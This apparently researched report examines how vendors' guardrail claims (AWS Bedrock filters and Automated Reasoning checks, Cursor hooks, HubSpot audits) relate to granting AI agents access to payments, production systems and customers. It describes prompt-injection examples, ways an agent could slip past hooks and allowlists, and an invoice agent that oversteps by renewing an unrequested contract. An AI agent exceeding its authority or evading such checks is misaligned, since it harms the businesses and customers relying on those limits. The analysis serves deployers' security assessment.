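# How vendor guardrail claims are used to justify giving AI agents access to critical business systems

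## AI agents, business systems and the safeguards between them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on other computer systems as well as produce text. Companies have begun to connect agents to the systems their businesses run on, such as customer databases, payment accounts and support inboxes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents.

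Vendors are the companies that sell agents, the models inside them, separate safety products or the platforms that agents act on. They usually advertise "guardrails", the trade's word for anything meant to stop or limit an agent's harmful outputs or actions. A guardrail claim is a vendor's public statement of what its guardrail prevents or how well it works. The deployer, the organization that connects an agent to its own systems, decides how much the agent may do there and can treat a guardrail claim as a reason to allow more. Whether it is a good reason depends on what the guardrail checks and where in the system it operates.

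### How an agent acts

Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. Staufer and colleagues used stricter criteria for the 30 products in their index. Each product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms for automating company tasks. Staufer and colleagues also note that a chatbot's bad output usually does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

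The model inside an agent still only produces text, and other software carries out the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model this message with the shop's instructions and a list of tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, in this case "issue refund, order 4471, $60". No money has moved yet. The harness passes the request to the shop's payment company with a credential, a secret key that identifies the shop, and the payment company pays the customer. The harness then returns the result, "refund issued", to the model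 as more text, and the model makes its next call, to email the customer. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

The payment company in this story receives a valid key and a well-formed request, but it cannot tell whether the model understood the complaint. The customer's message may also be dishonest. Outsiders can plant instructions in text that an agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Similarly, a message to the furniture shop could announce a new refund policy, and the model might follow it.

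### The access companies normally hold back

Production credentials are keys, tokens or accounts that let their holder change the live systems customers are using, rather than a test copy, so a mistake takes effect immediately. Many companies also limit their own engineers' access by having one person propose a change and another release it. The deletion at the software company PocketOS is the best-known example of what can go wrong when an agent has these credentials.

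Authority over money covers refunds, payments and purchases. Companies restrict it with spending limits and second signatures because money sent to the wrong party is hard to recover and a payment can commit the company to more than the sum involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The seller is approved and the amount is under the limit, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

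A company may also let an agent answer customers unsupervised. Customers then receive the agent's messages as the company's word before any employee has read them, and a message may promise a refund the company does not owe or reveal another customer's data. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as an irreversible action. Of about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. However, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Claude classified the calls, often without information about the customer's wider system. The averages are mildly reassuring about agents in general, but a deployer can learn little from them about one agent with a payment key.

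The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organizations to deploy agents in increments and limit them to low-risk tasks. TechInformed reported that the joint guidance also calls for human approval of actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. OpenAI sells agents and has a commercial reason to encourage their use, but in its checklist for security chiefs it recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

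### The safeguards, in the order they meet an action

Suppose the furniture shop's agent is about to refund $600 for the $60 lamp. Several safeguards could come between the customer's message and the loss.

The first safeguard is model training. The vendor trains the model to follow its instructions and avoid harmful requests, which makes the bad refund less likely but cannot block it if the model produces the call anyway. Safeguards with this limit are called steering. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often models attempted forbidden actions and how often those actions took effect. Under one kind of added stress, task complexity, Llama 3.1 attempted violations 82% of the time and completed them 41% of the time, because checks outside the model stopped the rest. Counting only the completed violations would have missed about half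 of the attempts. Llama 3.1 is an old model, so its rate is no guide to current ones.

Written instructions are also a form of steering. The shop can write "never refund more than the price paid", and the model will read that sentence in the same stream of text as the customer's message. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested a written safety guide on agents that use third-party "skills", which are add-on packages for particular tasks. The guide helped little when agents could choose whether to open it, because they had to suspect a danger before they would look. Loading the guide every time made the agents much safer, but it also raised the average rate of needless caution on 40 harmless skills from 1.88% to 22.5%. The paper recommends using such guides as a supplement to controls in the harness.

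A content filter is a classifier, often a smaller model, that checks text or images going into or out of the main model. If the filter flags a message, the harness can drop it. The filter can catch only what it recognizes in the material that passes through it. A filter for abusive language, for example, will let through a $600 refund that is politely worded.

Some products extend the idea from text to actions by having an automated checker review each tool call. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, relays Anthropic's own figures for one such checker, which wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic warns that the checker does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. *OSGuard* (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by adding hazards to tasks that an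 agent could already complete. Without a guardrail, the agent reached its goal while breaking a safety constraint in 37.8% of runs, and adding a guardrail brought only a small improvement.

Human approval can block anything the human notices. The harness pauses before issuing a refund, and an employee sees "$600, order 4471" and clicks no. But people stop reading the requests, or turn them off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of every action. New users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. That seems a fair reading for code, where a person can step in halfway, but a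 refund is completed in a single call, which leaves no chance to interrupt it.

Hard controls are limits that software outside the model enforces regardless of the model's output. The payment system can reject any refund above the price paid. The shop can issue a key that works only for refunds and expires within the hour. This is least privilege, the practice of giving an account only the permissions its task needs. A hard control can be as small as filling in one value. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, recommends that when a program already knows the order number, the program should fill it in instead of leaving it to the model. The agent then cannot refund the wrong order, even if the model mixes up the orders. OpenAI's enterprise guide distinguishes the two families this way: "Instructions may guide behavior; independent controls provide containment." Hard controls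 have a gap too, because they stop only what somebody thought to write a rule about. The invoice agent, for example, was within its transaction limit when it tried to renew the subscription.

Backups are the last safeguard. They let the company restore records after an agent has deleted or damaged them, provided that the agent's key doesn't give access to the copies. They can't block an action, reverse a payment or unsend an email.

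All of these are called guardrails, so a deployer who reads that a product has guardrails does not yet know whether anything would stop the $600 refund. A well-behaved model does not guarantee protection either. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

### When a claim opens the door

The licensing effect occurs when a deployer grants access because of a guardrail claim and would have withheld it otherwise. The second condition is the hard one to establish. Suppose the furniture shop stops having employees approve refunds, and its files contain the vendor's page about guardrails. The shop may have made the change because of that page, or it may have been short of staff and ready to make the change anyway, in which case there was no licensing effect. People can also give an agent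 more access simply because they are used to it, as the approval habits of Claude Code's users suggest.

Whether a guardrail deserved a company's trust is a separate question from why the company granted access. Reliance is justified when the safeguard covers the risk that the new access adds. For example, if the vendor promises a cap on refunds, the payment system enforces the cap, and the shop has tried and failed to get past it, then the shop has good grounds for letting the agent issue small refunds on its own. OpenAI similarly recommends starting with narrow access and considering wider access as evidence accumulates that the limits hold.

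A guardrail can also work as advertised and still leave the deployer worse off. Suppose a hypothetical shop's AI agent would issue 20 wrong refunds a month on its own, but employees who approve every refund let only two through. The vendor truthfully says its guardrail stops half of all wrong refunds, so the shop stops having employees approve them. Wrong refunds then rise from two a month to ten. To match the employees, the guardrail would have had to stop 18 of the 20, or 90%. The shop may still come out ahead, since ten wrong refunds of $60 cost less than a clerk, but it should recognize that it is accepting a risk the guardrail did not remove.

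Economists have studied this pattern in drivers. They call it risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes one feel protected. The classic study is Sam Peltzman's *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975). Engineering estimates implied that yearly highway deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman found that drivers' responses had offset almost all of this gain: some people inside cars were saved, but more pedestrians died and nonfatal accidents rose. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both the model and the conclusion. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefit was much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat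 Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for risk compensation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reached a result closer to Peltzman's. Among 1,307 drivers in Washington State, airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had used the added safety to drive faster, though they could not observe speed. Using data up to 2019, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, credited the stricter seatbelt laws with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. They saw little sign of extra deaths outside the car, although a few of their alternative calculations did show some. Peltzman now calls the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, maintains that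 critics dispute only the size of the effect. That slightly overstates the agreement, since Robertson rejected the conclusion itself, but most of the argument has been about size.

No figure from the research on risk compensation can be applied to AI agents. The effect may not even carry over from one human setting to another. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers on masks and found no consistent evidence for or against it. Drivers also adjust their speed from minute to minute, perhaps without noticing, while a company that gives an agent a payment key makes a decision that somebody can record and review. A closer parallel may be Peltzman's pedestrians, who were put at risk by protections for drivers. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises a similar worry about agents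 whose mistakes software can easily reverse. The developer gains speed by letting the agent guess and fail more often, while someone else has to deal with the failures.

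## What vendor guardrail claims promise and what the guardrails check

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock and sells safeguards for them. On its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS claims that the safeguards help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images and identify correct model responses with "up to 99% accuracy". Neither number measures the share of an agent's mistakes that the product would stop, though a company about to give an agent a payment key could read either one that way.

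### The 88% figure

AWS published the 88% figure in March 2025, when it released an image filter. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) says the safeguards help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content". A blog post about the same filter, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, instead says the product detects such content "with up to 88% accuracy".

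The share of harmful content blocked and accuracy are different quantities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploaded images are harmful. A filter that stops 88 of those 100 has blocked 88% of the harmful content. Accuracy also counts the harmless images that the filter correctly lets through, so a filter that blocked nothing would be right about 900 images and score 90%. AWS doesn't identify its test images in either place, and it doesn't give the share of harmless images that the filter wrongly blocks. "Up to" means that 88% is the best result, and AWS doesn't state the conditions that produced it.

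AWS is clearer about what counts as harmful. Its filters check for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to override the model's instructions). To demonstrate the misconduct filter, AWS asked for instructions on getting past a company's network security, once in words and once with a diagram, and it blocked both requests. In its technical documentation, *Block harmful images with content filters*, AWS says the image filter doesn't support images with embedded video and is still in preview in some regions.

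A $600 refund for a $60 lamp fits none of these categories. The prompt-attack filter might catch a customer message posing as a new refund policy, which makes it the most useful of the six filters for an agent. But AWS gives one figure for all six, so a deployer can't tell how well that filter works.

### The 99% figure

The higher number is for Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's answer with a written policy, such as a shop's rules on returns. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the answer into logic too, and a solver, a program that performs logical deduction, checks whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS bases its claim of "provable assurance" on the solver's deduction, which is exact, but the language models can make mistakes in the translations.

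AWS has also worded this claim in several ways. At launch in August 2025, it claimed up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The title of its launch blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses the vaguer phrase "verification accuracy". When the feature reached Australia in June 2026, AWS again used "detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

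A check that approves 99 of every 100 correct answers could also approve most of the false ones. A shop that lets an agent answer customers unsupervised mainly needs to know how many false answers the check approves.

None of the announcements names a test, but AWS researchers have since described one. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues ran the check on 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents. The answers in 377 pairs were correct. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran every pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

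| | Correct answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| The check approved | 169 | 10 |
| The check did not approve | 962 | 548 |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for this test. They define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions (1 − 10/1,689). A check that never approved anything would score 100%. Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are false. If only one answer in 100 is false, a check that approves everything still scores 99%.

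Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a check can score higher on soundness by confirming fewer answers, and they also report other measures. The check recognized 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%. If the advertised 99% comes from this line of work, it is probably soundness under another name. This is an inference, because the researchers posted the first version of the paper three months after the launch, and AWS may have been referring to another test.

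The results look better to a deployer who worries about false answers. The check withheld approval from 548 of the 558 bad answers (98%), but also from 85% of the good ones. Ten of the 179 answers it approved were bad, about one in 18. A third of the answers in the test set were bad, so a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes would probably have a smaller share of bad answers among those approved.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that, in a regulated business, a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless rejection, and that a rejected answer can go to an employee or back to the model for revision. In a trial with real business policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. That gain is partly circular because the same check graded the revised answers. When two other automated judges graded revised answers to the original test questions,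 soundness was 90% and 94%. Those judges make mistakes too, so the true figure could be higher.

The quality of the result also depends on the customer's work. In one case the researchers used Ryanair's refund policy, which denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated but granted them to passengers the airline had refused to board. The automatic translation missed that the second rule was an exception to the first, so the check rejected a correct answer as contradictory. After several person-hours of corrections, the check recognized 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, and some of them had guided the corrections. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), published a week after the Sydney announcement, likewise cautions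 that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined".

AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The checks only report their findings, and the AWS customer's own software has to decide whether to send the answer. They don't protect against prompt injection. They also validate only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the check may approve the claim if the policy has no variable for fake notes. The furniture shop has the same problem, because a shopper whose lamp arrived intact can write that it is broken, and "you are owed a refund" will then follow from the shop's policy.

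### Where the filters sit in an agent's loop

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of events. Suppose the furniture shop runs its refund agent on Bedrock. When a customer's message arrives, the harness sends it to the model in a call that names the shop's guardrail. The guardrail's filters check the message. If a filter flags it, Bedrock returns a prewritten refusal and discards whatever the model has generated. Otherwise, the filters check the model's response, and Bedrock blocks it, masks parts of it or returns it unchanged. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that the filters skip the model's reasoning text.

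Now suppose the response contains a tool call for the $600 refund. In a post on its security blog, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, AWS explains that an agent's exchanges with its tools flow "outside the model boundary, where model-level guardrails can't reach". The harness passes the amount and the order number to the payment company, and no filter checks them on the way. Data from tools and websites and messages from other agents can also influence the agent before a filter checks them. A better classifier would not fix this, because the problem is coverage, the share of possible routes to a harm that a guardrail checks.

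The customer's settings can narrow coverage further. The filters run only when a call names the guardrail or when the customer has attached one to a Bedrock agent, an option described in AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent*. An administrator can set an account-wide rule that rejects any model call without the required guardrail. Customers can also mark which parts of a prompt the filters should read, and AWS mentions search results as something they might leave out. For an agent that reads the web, search results are one place where an outsider would plant instructions.

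AWS's remedy in the security post is three more checkpoints, which the customer adds in code with Strands, AWS's toolkit for building agents:

- Before the model runs, the code checks incoming messages.
- Before a tool runs, the code checks the values that the agent is about to send to it.
- After a tool runs, the code checks the result before the agent uses it.

Only the check before a tool runs could stop the refund, but AWS's sample code sends just text values to the filter. A refund amount is normally a number, so the sample would skip it. Converting the amount to text wouldn't help much, since "600" fits none of the filter's categories.

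In the post, AWS is fairly open about this division of labour. It suggests adding simple local rules at the same checkpoint, and it assumes that the agent already has least-privilege access and "validated business logic". So the customer still has to write the rule that no refund may exceed the price paid.

### What AWS added for agents in 2026

In June 2026 AWS made it possible to run the filters outside the agent's own code. AgentCore, its platform for running agents, includes a gateway through which an agent's calls to tools, other agents and models can pass. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that the gateway's rules can use the filters, "ensuring consistent enforcement regardless of agent autonomy". This placement is better because an agent can't skip a check that runs on another system, provided that its calls go through the gateway.

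A day earlier, AWS had released a separate API for running single filters at any step of an agent's work. According to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), it returns only scores, and the customer's software determines whether anything is blocked. Both products use the same kind of filter, but only the one at the gateway can block a call by itself.

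The gateway also needs to be configured. Jinno (2026), a consultant at the Japanese company Classmethod, describes doing this in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. Jinno had to choose between a mode that only logs violations and one that enforces the rules. Each filter rule had to name the action it covered and the part of the request to read. It also needed a threshold, which for violent content defaulted to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

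In enforcement mode, the gateway rejects any action that no rule permits. Jinno therefore added one rule that permitted everything and let the violence filter override it. This worked, but any tool connected later would be usable immediately and unfiltered until somebody wrote a rule for it. The filter blocked an English death threat every time. In one setup, it blocked a Japanese threat in three of four attempts, and Jinno suspects that the score was fluctuating around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they show that an enforced filter can give different results for the same sentence.

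The gateway can also enforce rules that involve no judgment about language. A sample rule from AWS lets an account named "refund-agent" issue refunds only when the amount is below $500. This rule would stop the $600 refund but allow a $400 refund for the same lamp, because it checks the amount against a fixed limit and not against the lamp's price. It also works only if the customer attaches a policy engine, the component that applies such rules. The security company Trend Micro warns that without one, agents can call any tool available through the gateway. Still, the refund limit is a much better reason to let an agent issue refunds alone than either of the advertised percentages.

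### Cursor's hard controls and steering

Cursor sells a code editor with an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In *LLM Safety and Controls*, part of its documentation for companies, Cursor separates hard controls from steering. The hard controls include command restrictions, approvals, sandboxes that isolate the agent, and hooks, which are scripts that can reject an operation. Steering includes written rules, which Cursor calls "suggestions, not guarantees". In *Security and Privacy Hardening*, Cursor advises companies to use steering alongside hard controls, "never instead of them".

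Cursor then warns that three safeguards a buyer might take for hard limits are not security boundaries. The first is the allowlist, the commands the agent may run without asking, which a persistent agent or a prompt injection might bypass. The second is the ignore file, which lists files the AI should not read, though an agent may find other ways to read them. The third is the safety systems of model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which attackers can trick. Cursor adds that no security boundary separates the agent from the programmer's own account, so if the programmer can open a file that holds a production key, the agent may be able to open it too.

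Other passages in Cursor's documentation are more reassuring. In *Agent Security*, Cursor tells users to use the ignore file "to block agent access to specific files", but omits the warning. The enterprise documentation also describes the default for terminal commands in two conflicting ways. According to one passage, Cursor requires the user's approval before any command runs. According to another, the default since version 3.6 is Auto-review, which runs allowlisted commands, sandboxes others where it can, and leaves the rest to an AI classifier. Cursor's May 2026 documentation did not mention Auto-review, so the passage about approval is probably out of date. A security reviewer who quoted it could credit the product with a human check that the default no longer provides.

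A Cursor agent was involved in the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, and not all of these warnings are known to predate it. Cursor wrote in its October 2025 documentation that it did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible. In the same document, it told users that the ignore file could block the agent from accessing specific files "at all". The warnings about ignore files and model providers had appeared by May 2026, but it is unclear whether customers could read them before the deletion.

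Cursor recommends hooks as the control for operations that must not happen. *Hooks for security and platform teams* (Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak) promotes products from Cursor's partners that use hooks to "enforce least-privilege policies" and to prevent "dangerous tool calls". But when a hook crashes, takes too long or returns a garbled reply, the agent's action goes ahead by default, according to Cursor's technical reference, *Hooks*. To stop the action, a customer has to change the failClosed setting, which Cursor recommends doing for hooks that are critical to security.

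Cursor's own examples may have this flaw. According to Cursor's reference, a hook script returns 0 if it worked and 2 to block the action, while any other number means the hook failed and the action proceeds. But in the enterprise documentation, a sample hook for keeping the agent away from files with secret keys returns 3, and another for stopping prompts that contain such keys returns 1. If the software follows the reference, both would detect the key and let it through. A deployer can test this in a few minutes by planting a fake key.

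A hook can reliably block the commands it recognizes and still miss other ways of doing the same thing. One of Cursor's sample hooks is meant to stop the agent from using Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, by blocking any command that contains "git" followed by a space. An agent could write the same Git command into a file and then run the file, and the hook would check only the file's name, not the Git command inside it.

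Coverage also depends on where the agent runs. Cursor suggests its cloud agents to companies that want stronger isolation, but hooks don't run during a cloud agent's early read-only turns, and the hooks made for external tools never run in cloud agents. A more general hook does run there and can check the same calls, so a company that moves its agents to the cloud may have to rewrite its rules to keep the protection it had.

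### Questions that fix the scope of a claim

The AWS and Cursor cases suggest six questions to ask about any guardrail claim. The table gives the answers for three of the safeguards.

| Question | Bedrock content filters | Automated Reasoning checks | Cursor hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it check? | Text and images, for six kinds of harmful content | Whether an answer follows from the customer's policy | Whatever the customer's script looks for |
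| At which point? | The model's input and response, and other points the customer adds | An answer that the model has finished | Chosen steps, such as before a command runs |
| Is it on by default? | No | No, and it only reports | No |
| What test data does the figure rest on? | AWS names none | AWS names none in its announcements | Cursor gives no figure |
| Does it hold against deliberate attack? | One category covers prompt attacks, with no separate figure | It has no protection against prompt injection | It depends on the script |
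| What happens when the check fails? | The software that calls the filter decides | The customer's software decides | The action goes ahead unless the customer changes a setting |

AWS and Cursor deserve credit for publishing most of these answers. AWS has a list headed "What Automated Reasoning checks don't do", but the list is in its documentation for engineers. On its product page, AWS promises "provably truthful responses" and doesn't mention that the checks only report their findings or that they offer no protection against prompt injection. A manager who approves an agent's access after reading only the product page could easily miss both limits.

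The date of a test matters as well as its data. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing their guardrails. The updates may well improve the filters, but a percentage from March 2025 may apply to a version that is no longer in use.

Deliberate attacks need separate assessment because attackers can keep trying until something gets through. If a filter stops 88% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 72% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Repeated attempts don't weaken a limit on refund size, but an attacker could still collect many small refunds unless the shop also caps the total.

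Products that use the same filter can respond differently when it fails. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, has a gateway that can send messages between agents to Bedrock Guardrails for checking. According to MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, if the call to Bedrock fails while "fail-open" is enabled, the gateway lets the message through unchecked. If the customer has disabled fail-open, the gateway returns an error. In Jinno's test of AWS's own gateway, a badly written rule kept the filter from running, and the gateway rejected even harmless requests. A furniture shop might reasonably want its agent to keep answering questions about delivery dates while the filter is down, but it would probably not want the agent to keep issuing refunds.

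## What vendors publish about testing, and what certificates attest

AWS and Cursor publish a good deal about the limits of their guardrails. A buyer also needs to know whether anyone has tested the whole agent, with its tools connected, and how often it did the wrong thing. Few vendors publish that information, and they more often offer a certificate or an audit report, in which an outside firm confirms that the vendor meets a set of requirements. Most of those requirements concern how the company is run, so an agent can make many mistakes without putting the certificate at risk.

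### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues built the 2025 AI Agent Index to record what developers disclose. They chose 30 agents from 95 candidates: 13 business platforms, 12 chat assistants with tools, and five agents that operate a browser or device. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from documentation, websites, demos and papers, and a second person reviewed every entry. They ran no experiments on the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

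Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, containment (such as running the agent on an isolated virtual machine), the risks the developer evaluated, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, programs for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. The team found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents.

| What the team found | Agents, out of 30 |
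|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A program for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |

Business platforms, the products most likely to hold a payment key, had the largest gaps. 66% of their safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Seven of the 13 platforms described options for setting up guardrails but did not describe any containment. Vendors of tools for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules that the customer has to choose and turn on. Six of the 13 platforms can run agents that start on a trigger, such as a new email, and finish the task with no human involved.

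The count of 135 empty fields is a rough measure. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and only eight agents had any, so an empty field there may mean there were none to record. Even if that field was empty for all the other 22 agents, 54% of the remaining safety fields would still be empty. A filled field can also contain very little information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, but its entries on evaluations refer the reader to the safety report for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on.

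An empty field in the index is harder to interpret. The University of Cambridge says in its announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that developers are "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which is a stronger claim than the index makes. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found nothing public and kept "None" for confirmed absence. The index shows that an outsider usually can't tell whether a developer marked "None found" never tested its agent or tested it thoroughly and shared the results only with customers.

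The index describes the agents as of December 31, 2025, so some entries are probably out of date. The project's website, AI Agent Index, lists the 2025 edition as the latest.

### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells software for managing customer records, marketing and sales. Its customers can create Breeze agents by filling in templates, without writing code. Staufer and colleagues examined Breeze as one of three case studies. They found that actions require approval by default, although a customer can let automatically triggered agents run without it. The agents mostly act on the customer's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere. HubSpot constrains them through tool permissions and user roles, which are closer to hard controls than a content filter is. However, Breeze was one of four products in the index with no documented way to stop a running agent.

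The team found little public evidence of testing. They found that HubSpot uses PurpleLlama, a set of open safety tools from Meta, and that the security firm Packetlabs had carried out a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system. They found no account of the method or results.

On its AI trust page, HubSpot invites customers to read its model cards to learn about everything "from the models we use to our safety measures". The card for HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* covers 14 agents. Under "Security Controls", it lists the NIST AI RMF, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and the OWASP LLM AI Checklist for every agent. The first is voluntary risk-management guidance from the US standards agency, and the second is a list of common security risks in software built on language models. The list is the same for an agent that answers customers as for one that suggests blog topics, and the card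 gives no test results for either.

HubSpot has more evidence than the card suggests. In autumn 2025, before the index's cutoff date, it announced on its *Trust Center* a summary of a new outside penetration test that included the language models behind its AI features. According to HubSpot, the summary describes the scope, methods, key findings and fixes. HubSpot restricts some security documents to customers and to people who accept a confidentiality agreement. A customer may therefore be able to read evidence that a team limited to public sources could not count, so "None found" may not mean that no evidence exists.

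Even the full results of a penetration test would answer only part of the buyer's question. Testers look for ways to break in, steal data or make the system misbehave, but they don't normally measure how often the agent gives an honest customer the wrong refund. Salesforce publishes even less about the test of its rival product, Agentforce. Its *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) leaves out all findings and refers readers to an audit report for an outside assessment of how the company handles vulnerabilities. Salesforce has a decent reason to withhold the findings, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the buyer learns only that a test took place.

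The commercial review site G2 tests the behaviour of customer-service agents by giving them 50 standard tasks. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that HubSpot's agent passed 18.5 of them on average. G2 separately rated the agent's responses at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy. Missing tasks count as failures, so the low pass rate may partly reflect jobs the product was never set up to do. The policy score is more worrying for a shop that wants to let the agent answer customers unsupervised, although the shop would need to repeat the test with its own policies.

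### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates examine

SOC 2 is the audit report that American business customers most often request from software vendors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs it. Strictly speaking, it is an attestation rather than a certificate, meaning that an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which the auditor checks by sampling records. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the vendor closed their accounts on time.

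HubSpot's 2025 SOC 2 Type II report covered May 2024 to April 2025. HubSpot says the report included every feature on general release by the end of that period, "including Breeze". A salesperson could truthfully tell the furniture shop that SOC 2 covers Breeze, and the shop might then assume that an auditor had examined the agent's decisions.

A SOC 2 report does not show how often an AI agent issues wrong refunds. SOC 2 has five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. Processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorized, is the most relevant to wrong refunds. HubSpot describes its report as covering security, availability and confidentiality. Even if a vendor added processing integrity, the auditor would examine the vendor's controls over processing and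 would not count the wrong refunds in one customer's shop.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires a company to identify its security risks, choose controls for them, check that the controls work, and correct what doesn't. An outside certification body audits whether the company does this. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It requires policies, named people in charge, and a process for assessing the risks and effects of the company's AI systems. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for an agent.

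Suppose the furniture shop's vendor has all three documents. Only approved engineers can change the agent's software, the vendor encrypts customer data, and a committee has reviewed the risk of wrong refunds. The agent then refunds $600 for the $60 lamp. Every control the auditors examined may have worked that day, but the shop's own payment system, which was outside the scope of all three audits, had no refund limit. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the business using it, and neither can see everything the other contributes. A certificate for the platform covers only the platform's contribution.

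### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

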